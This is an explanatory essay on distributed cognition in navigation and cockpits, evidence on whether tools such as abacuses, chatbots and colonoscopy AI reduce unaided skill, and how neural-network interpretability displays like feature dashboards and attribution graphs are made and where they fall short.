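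Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly many errors on the ships they observed, but the teams caught virtually all of them. One reason is that sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting. The person who receives a wrong number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can guess what happened, though nobody seems to have planned this.

The corrections also show who understands the work. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, somebody asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. If the ship was 10 miles out and sailed at 10 miles an hour, his mark would be 40 miles out. The ship would get there at 1500, with one hour left for a four-hour trip back. The right answer is 25 miles out, which takes another hour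 and a half to reach and two and a half hours to return from. The novice used his instruments correctly but didn't understand the problem, as a more experienced sailor saw at once.

Hutchins writes of the steps in the fix cycle that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it" (quoted in Blomberg, *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*). Together the steps compute the ship's position, although nobody on the team follows all of them as they happen. Hutchins therefore studies the team and its instruments as one system, and describes how information moves from the landscape to the sights, the intercom, the log and the chart. This approach is distributed cognition, the view that some cognitive work belongs to a system of people and artifacts rather than to one mind.

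A team can improve its method without anyone planning it. When a ship's gyrocompass failed, the bearing takers could measure only the angle between the bow and each landmark. To get a bearing for the chart, the team had to add this angle to the magnetic compass heading and two corrections. Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions, but working out the ship's true heading first and then adding each angle to it takes five. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the plotter and the recorder settled into an efficient way of sharing this arithmetic, partly by unconsciously adjusting to each other.

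### Remembering speeds in a cockpit

Before landing, an airliner has to fly more slowly than its wings can manage in their normal shape, so the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps. If they slow down too much before doing this, the plane may stall and lose height. The minimum safe speed depends on the plane's weight and how far the panels are extended. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins explains how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, keep track of this speed.

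About half an hour before landing, while the crew are not too busy, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 and puts it where both pilots can see it. The pilot also reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to these places around the edge of an airspeed dial:

| Speed (knots) | Meaning |
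|---|---|
| 227 | Minimum with slats and flaps in |
| 177 | Minimum with slats out |
| 152 | Minimum with slats out and flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 | Landing speed with slats out and flaps at 40 degrees |

As the plane slows, the needle moves round the dial towards the first marker, and the pilot flying calls for the slats. The pilots can see how close the needle is to the marker, so they don't have to remember 227 or compare it with the speed on the dial.

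For the final approach, an orange marker on the airspeed dial shows the target speed, and the pilot who isn't flying has to speak up if the plane is more than 5 knots too fast or too slow. The base of the marker is about 10 knots wide, so the speed is within this limit if the needle points to any part of it. The designers never intended pilots to use the base this way. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar Boeing dial told Hutchins that the specifications didn't even give a width for the base.

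Hutchins argues that speed bugs give pilots a different task, judging whether the airspeed needle is close to a bug, and don't improve their memories. He therefore rejects the common description of the bugs as a memory aid, and attributes memory for the speeds to the cockpit as a whole. Norman drew the same distinction between what a person can do alone and what the person and the paper can do together.

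The pilots also check the two dials against each other and against the card. This would reveal a misplaced marker, but not a wrong card. If someone had opened the booklet at 112,000 pounds, the card and both dials would match, but the speeds would be too low. To catch that mistake, a pilot would have to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it.

Pilots can follow the procedure and set the speed bugs correctly without knowing why heavier planes have to fly faster. Lift grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the minimum speed grows roughly with the square root of the weight. A pilot who understands this can predict that a plane 10% lighter would have a minimum of about 215 knots instead of 227, and might notice a misprinted card.

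### Whether instruments can be part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a related claim about individuals in *The Extended Mind*. They argue that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning the shape in the head takes about 1,000.

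Clark and Chalmers apply the same principle to memory. Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They say he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that something can be connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. They also hold that thinking must involve states with a meaning of their own. The marks in Otto's notebook mean "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what such marks stand for.

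Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that a single neuron doesn't think either, so what matters is the part something plays in the whole system. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) adds that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how brain states get their meaning. Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers also rely on what the notebook does for Otto. So the disagreement is about whether playing the same part is enough.

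The navigation team raises a further problem. Otto is clearly the one who uses the notebook, but Blomberg points out that the team has no such central person, and that Hutchins attributes perception and memory to the team itself. Adams and Aizawa would accept that the team computes but not that it thinks. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires Hutchins's account of navigation but argues that it would be just as convincing without the vocabulary of cognitive science.

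Zhang and Patel use the idea of distributed cognition without taking a position on whether such systems can think. That is reasonable here too, because whether they can think doesn't change what anyone can explain. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he can't say why the museum is on 53rd Street unless he has also written down the reason and understood it.

### Who comprehends the result

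On the ship, at least one person can usually explain the whole calculation. The senior members have done the junior jobs, and in open water one of them does all the work alone. Near land they need a team because one person doesn't have time to do it all, not because the method is too hard to understand.

In larger collaborations, there may be no such person. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it themselves, or only the group knows it. He thought it rational to rely on other experts, because nobody has the time or training to check everything. This reliance gives the authors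 good reason to believe the result, but it doesn't enable each of them to explain it.

Someone could presumably explain each part of the physics paper, but when computers do some of the work, there can be parts that nobody can explain. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. He later described a stronger kind of opacity, in which people could never know all these steps because of their own limits. Checking a billion steps of a computer simulation at one step a second, for example, would take almost 32 years without sleep. Forecasters can still check whether a weather simulation is reliable by comparing its forecasts with the weather that follows. People can therefore have good evidence that a system performs well even when nobody involved comprehends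 how it reached a particular result.

However, people don't always need to follow every step to understand a result. A meteorologist may be able to explain that a storm turned north because an area of high pressure blocked its path, and predict what it would have done otherwise, without seeing any of the simulation's arithmetic. But somebody has to find that explanation, and the simulation can produce its forecast even if nobody does, just as a computer can check a proof that no one has read.

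### Limits of the field studies

Hutchins's evidence comes from a small number of settings. The ships he studied belonged to one navy. He flew as an observer on more than 100 flights, on many kinds of airliner, but his cockpit paper, which he calls a "somewhat stylized account", follows one airline's manual for one aircraft.

The tasks are also unusually stable. Crews set the approach speeds on nearly every flight, and Hutchins never saw a crew fail to do so. Blomberg cites the researchers Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi's argument that distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with a clear overall goal. It may be less useful for a research group still working out what its problem is. Even in aviation, good performance on ordinary days is a limited guide to performance when something goes wrong. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins notes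 that modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but automated ones can create new kinds of problems when something fails.

None of these studies had a comparison group. Hutchins compares the cockpit with an imaginary one that has no speed bugs. He also compares Navy navigation with that of Micronesian sailors, who find distant islands without charts, but the two groups differ in far more than their instruments. Seifert and Hutchins give no error counts for the ships, and their records could not include errors that neither the crew nor the observers noticed. All the teams they watched worked satisfactorily, so they could not compare successful teams with failing ones to see which arrangements mattered most.

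Hutchins acknowledges that he can't tell how well the pilots themselves remember the speeds. Observing crews with working instruments also can't show whether years of relying on speed bugs make pilots worse at managing without them.

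## Studies of what people can do once the tool is taken away

The direct way to find out how well people manage without a tool is to take it away and give them a test.

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks what people can do without a tool depends on the kind of tool it was. In an essay for Nautilus, he calls a tool a complementary cognitive artifact if practised users can eventually set it aside and work with a mental copy of it. His examples include the abacus and the slide rule. A competitive cognitive artifact, such as a mechanical calculator or satellite navigation, does the work for its users, so without it they are, in his words, "no better than when we started."

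Other people worry that competitive artifacts leave their users worse off, because learners may miss the practice that would have taught them a skill and experts may lose a skill they already have. Researchers can detect the harm to learners by comparing them with learners who had no tool, and the harm to experts by comparing them with their own earlier performance.

### The abacus in the head

A Japanese abacus uses place value, like a counting board. Each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To show 52, the user moves the five-bead in the tens column and two one-beads in the ones column. To add 36, the user moves three more one-beads in the tens column, then the five-bead and another one-bead in the ones column, and reads off 88. Children in India, China, Japan and Singapore learn to do this first with a real abacus and then with an imagined one.

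People can internalise an abacus but not a calculator, probably because an abacus user carries out every step of the addition. The steps are the same when the beads are imaginary. A calculator does the adding out of sight, so someone who repeats the same key presses a thousand times learns only where the keys are.

Some evidence suggests that practised abacus users picture the beads. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* reports that children in India held the imagined abacus in visual memory as a series of separate columns. Verbal distractions hardly affected their calculations, but did affect those of people without abacus training.

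Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary pupils can learn mental abacus. At a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, they randomly assigned 204 children aged five to seven to three extra hours a week of either abacus training or standard mathematics. After three years, the abacus group scored 0.60 standard deviations higher in arithmetic, so its average child did better than about 73% of the other group. The advantage on two standardised tests was smaller, at 0.24 and 0.13 standard deviations.

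The training didn't produce lasting improvements in working memory, reasoning or the ability to rotate shapes mentally. It also had no reliable effect on the children's understanding of place value. The researchers tested this with problems such as 436 = 6 + ___ + 30, which were the closest the trial came to measuring comprehension. The children had internalised a way of calculating, but there is little sign that they understood numbers better than the other children in the trial.

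The benefit in arithmetic is also less certain than it looks. By chance, the abacus group was already better at arithmetic when the trial began. The analysis allowed for this, but Barner and colleagues still advise caution about the size of the effect until someone repeats the trial. Most of the benefit went to children who started with better spatial memory, and it took more than 100 hours of lessons. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) found no significant advantage in calculation for first- and second-grade pupils.

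### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a similar test of a chatbot in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help.

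The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, with the teachers' solutions, their notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

| Help during practice | Practice score (%) | Exam score without help (%) |
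|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. Part of its effect on practice probably came from telling students whether their answers were right, which it couldn't do in the exam.

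Students who practiced with the ordinary chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' study are more likely to have copied its answers without working through them than to have learned the wrong methods from its mistakes. Their most common message was a request for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered their practice scores about as much as its errors in reasoning, even though they knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the slips. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for answers to the practice problems, but students did not do especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, as they should have if it had taught them the wrong methods.

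The students didn't notice the effect on their learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

The trial also complicates Krakauer's distinction, because the same model did harm in one form and not in the other. But even the tutor wasn't a complementary artifact in his sense, since its users did no better once it was taken away than students who had practised with textbooks.

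These sessions covered only about 15% of one semester's mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covered nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It found that students spent less time studying and learned less. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence about the cause, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to one school.

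### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Chatbots no longer typically get half of their answers wrong. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used a later model, GPT-5, and gave it the correct solutions in advance. Its three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in all, are the strongest recent evidence that AI help can reduce unaided performance soon afterwards.

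In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fractions online, going up to three-step problems such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some had the assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

However, the researchers excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right. People who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the assistant, so more of them remained in the group that had it. The analysis left out only 6 of 191 people in that group, compared with 43 of 163 in the other.

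The second experiment fixed this by testing 667 people before any of them got help. The difference was then much smaller, 71% compared with 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

The results also varied with how people said they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Share of the group | Last three problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
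| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

People who asked the assistant for hints did about as well as those who never had it. This fits the idea that people learn from a tool when they still carry out the steps themselves. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more determined. All three groups had done about equally well on the first test, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of determination.

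The experiments also can't show whether people had learned less or just didn't feel like working out fractions after a machine had been doing it for them. Participants took the final test immediately, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues emphasise the loss of persistence as well as performance.

Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library, and a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

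### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

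But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The analysis adjusted for the patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the detection rate after the change was only 25.3%. The doctors may have relied on the AI too much, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

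Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
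|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly better or worse at working without AI. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappears after allowing for which of them did the examinations. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Some doctors did so few examinations that the study could also have missed a small effect. The experienced doctors had not benefited from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

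The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is removed. That would point to a change in attention more than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

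*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that before-and-after comparisons can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients. It proposes giving a tool to different teams at randomly chosen times and testing their unaided performance throughout. The evidence that AI makes experts lose their skills is suggestive but weak until someone does this with doctors. The evidence that learners miss out on practice is better because it comes from randomised trials.

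### Why it matters if the tool is always there

One could reply that these tests are artificial because nobody takes the tool away in ordinary life. Few people can work out a square root by hand, but this hardly matters because they have calculators, and Whitehead would have counted it as progress.

This is a good reply for many skills, but it fails when the tool stops working. That is one reason the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. The reply also fails when the tool is working but its users have to judge its output.

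Suppose someone wants to multiply 73 by 27 but types 73 × 270, and the calculator shows 19,710. Anyone who knows that 70 × 30 is 2,100 can see that this is wrong. They need a sense of how large the answer should be, which people usually get from doing arithmetic, but they don't need to be able to do long multiplication. So people may safely lose part of a skill as long as they keep the part they need for checking.

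People who check a tool's work sometimes need nearly all the skill they would need to do the work without it. When an AI system marks a spot in a patient's bowel, the doctor can look at the spot and decide whether it is an adenoma. If the system misses an adenoma, no mark shows the doctor where to look, so finding it takes as careful a search as it did before AI. Doctors who have stopped searching carefully can still catch the system's false alarms, but they will miss most of the adenomas it misses.

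People can also miss errors they have the skill to catch. The Turkish students knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the chatbot's mistakes, but copied them anyway. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but would also give its users less reason to look for them.

People can use another tool for some of the checking, as mathematicians do with Lean. But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. If that statement differs from the theorem the mathematician had in mind, the proof can still pass, and only someone who understands the subject will notice the difference.

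## How displays of neural network internals are made

People who need to judge a machine's output can also look at how the machine produced it. This is hard with a neural network, even for someone who can print every number in it. A large language model contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the output, so no programmer decided what any of them was for. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why the network behaves as it does.

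The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. With weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 3 and 4, the total is 2, so the activation is 2. With inputs of 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the activation is 0. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with the input. A feature is a neuron, or a fixed combination of neurons, that responds to a recognisable pattern in the input, such as a curved edge or a mention of Texas.

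A display has to pick out a few neurons or combinations of neurons and help people work out what they respond to. Finding the right combination can take most of the effort.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Early displays were mostly for networks that recognise images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced two tools. One shows a network's activations live as it processes video from a webcam, so a user can hold up an object and see which neurons respond. The other creates an image that activates a chosen neuron strongly, a technique called feature visualization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this technique to how neuroscientists look for the stimulus that makes a brain cell fire most.

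The program looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey, and the neuron's activation is 3x₁ − x₂. Without a penalty there is no best image, because making the first pixel brighter always helps. If the penalty is x₁² + x₂² and λ is ½, the best image has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, which are the neuron's own weights.

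There is no such shortcut for a neuron deep inside a network. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, changes all the pixels slightly in the right direction, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows one image at the start and after 4, 48 and 2,048 steps.

The penalty, or regularization, matters because a huge number of images can activate a neuron strongly, and most of them look like static to a person. Designers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image as it develops, or shift it at random so that only patterns that tolerate these changes remain. This makes the pictures recognisable, but some of what they show comes from the designer's choices, so a smooth picture doesn't prove that the neuron responds most strongly to smooth images.

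The picture also leaves out the neuron's weaker responses and what the rest of the network does with its output. One well-known neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who saw only one picture could easily miss one of the two.

### Maps of a whole layer

Shan Carter, who wrote about the typeface tool with Nielsen, introduced activation atlases with several colleagues in 2019. An atlas covers all the neurons in one layer of a network together. Making one takes four steps:

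1. Run about a million photographs through the network. For one patch of each photograph, record the activations of every neuron in the layer, which gives a list of several hundred numbers.
2. Have a program place each list as a point on a flat page, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible.
3. Divide the page into a grid and average the lists in each square.
4. Use feature visualization to draw an image that would produce roughly that average, and put it in the square.

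The second step distorts distances. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from one another, while in a space of 500 dimensions, 501 can. If a layer represents twenty dog breeds as equally distinct, any flat map will make some of them look more alike than others. Averaging also loses information. If a square contains both patches of fur and patches of car wheel, its picture shows something that was in none of the photographs. Rare patterns also disappear in the average.

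The program in *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) links any two inputs whose activations are within a certain distance of each other, then increases the distance and records when groups merge. It charts these merges instead of drawing a flat map. The charts show at which layer a network separates, for example, cats from dogs. By design, they omit the shape of each group.

### Feature dashboards

The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was a problem for anyone who wanted to interpret networks one neuron at a time. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over several neurons.

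A network might use two neurons, whose activations can be negative, to represent three concepts. Dogs push the pair of activations towards (1, 0), bridges towards (−0.5, 0.87), and taxes towards (−0.5, −0.87). A text about bridges might then produce (−1, 1.73), where the two activations together represent "bridge" but neither does alone.

To find such combinations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activations in terms of a much larger number of features. Training minimises

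‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and each f is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first part measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features. In the example, two units of "bridge" reproduce (−1, 1.73) with a penalty of 2λ. One unit of "dog", three of "bridge" and one of "tax" give the same activations with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the simpler description.

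The features come out of training without names, so researchers make a page, or dashboard, for each. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), each page shows the snippets of text that activate the feature most, with the relevant words highlighted, and other snippets that activate it more weakly. It also lists the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to output next. The reader looks for what the snippets have in common and writes a label for the feature.

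Labeling a feature from snippets of text can go wrong even when the feature is simple. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that is active when a model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They first thought it meant "the sum ends in 5", because of what came next in the snippets. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. Nobody can test every relevant input for a feature that seems to be about, say, refusing a request.

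Features can also be narrower than people expect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. They had to group related features by hand.

A person labeling one feature a minute, without sleep, would need 57 years to label a set of 30 million, so researchers have language models write most labels. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open software that collects the examples that activate each feature most strongly and asks a model to explain them. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), however, found human labels more reliable.

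Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons before describing them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, but the researchers also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons strongly, but they show less about weak activations, which the descriptions mostly leave out.

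### Attribution graphs

A dashboard describes one feature at a time. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and how strongly, as a model produced one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed their version on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They build a graph like this:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons. It takes the same inputs and tries to produce the same outputs, but with only a few features active at once. In Haiku, an average of 235 out of 30 million features are active for each token.
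2. Choose a prompt and add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another.
3. Calculate each feature's direct influence on each later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, their influences are 1 and −0.6, and together they contribute 0.4.
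4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program multiplies the strengths along every path to the answer and keeps only the features that matter most.
5. Group similar features by hand. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but if all that matters is that it starts with D, they can share a box.
6. Test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match.

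*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital. This group and the Texas features both activate a group that makes the model output "Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the route through Texas at once.

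Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento.

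The tests don't always give the predicted result. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because they usually change a whole group of features and the researchers pick the layer at which the change has the largest effect.

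### What the graphs leave out

Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

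The graphs normally omit inactive features too, although these can be important. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for "can't answer". To explain why the model made something up about a person, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

The graph shows error terms, but nobody can interpret them. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost everything the graph showed for the disguised words was error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

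They published several measures of how much the method captures:

- Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They left out easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.
- With error terms, about 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, on average. The rest began in error terms.
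- A more lenient measure, completeness, counts how much of the direct input to the important features comes from other features or the prompt. Its average was 80%.

These figures are for graphs before pruning. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what happens as they prune more heavily:

| Features and other items kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
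| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The diagrams in Lindsey and colleagues' papers are even simpler than the graphs, because they omit necessary but dull features such as "this is a maths problem". The researchers didn't measure how much the diagrams capture. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

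Researchers explore the graphs in an interactive display, where they can follow a path, open a feature's dashboard and group features. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the display takes time to learn. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software that makes the graphs from openly available models and lets users change features and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the display, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups.

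Draye and colleagues have since made the replacement model easier to train as well, training one for a model with about a billion parameters in 17 hours on a single machine with eight processors. They report tracing about 80% of the influence back to the prompt, with completeness of about 95%. Both figures are higher than Anthropic's, but they come from different, fairly small models, so they don't show that the method now captures 80% of what a leading model does.

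### The return to single neurons

All these replacement models and autoencoders rest on the assumption that single neurons are too muddled to interpret, which several groups challenged in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features, and traced circuits using neurons alone. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse on every measure they tried, but they had compared neurons with a different kind of learned feature, in a different model.

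In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to make the case that neurons were muddled. In his new account, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. Another of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the end of training will find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, because they miss the "diy" step that connects them.

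Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons in a language model at 1.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tools have changed since then. He also acknowledges that the new figure depends on what counts as a single job.

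A label based only on when a neuron is active can miss the neuron's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron's machine-written label, which is based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

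Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity inside a model into words, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The lens is also selective in what it shows. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it relies on an average over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise, and they offer a version that filters out much of that noise.

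There may be too many neurons to read, even if each one is easy to understand. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the parts of a Qwen model that were in use, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in each layer for every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete account of how a model chose one token therefore gets longer as models grow.

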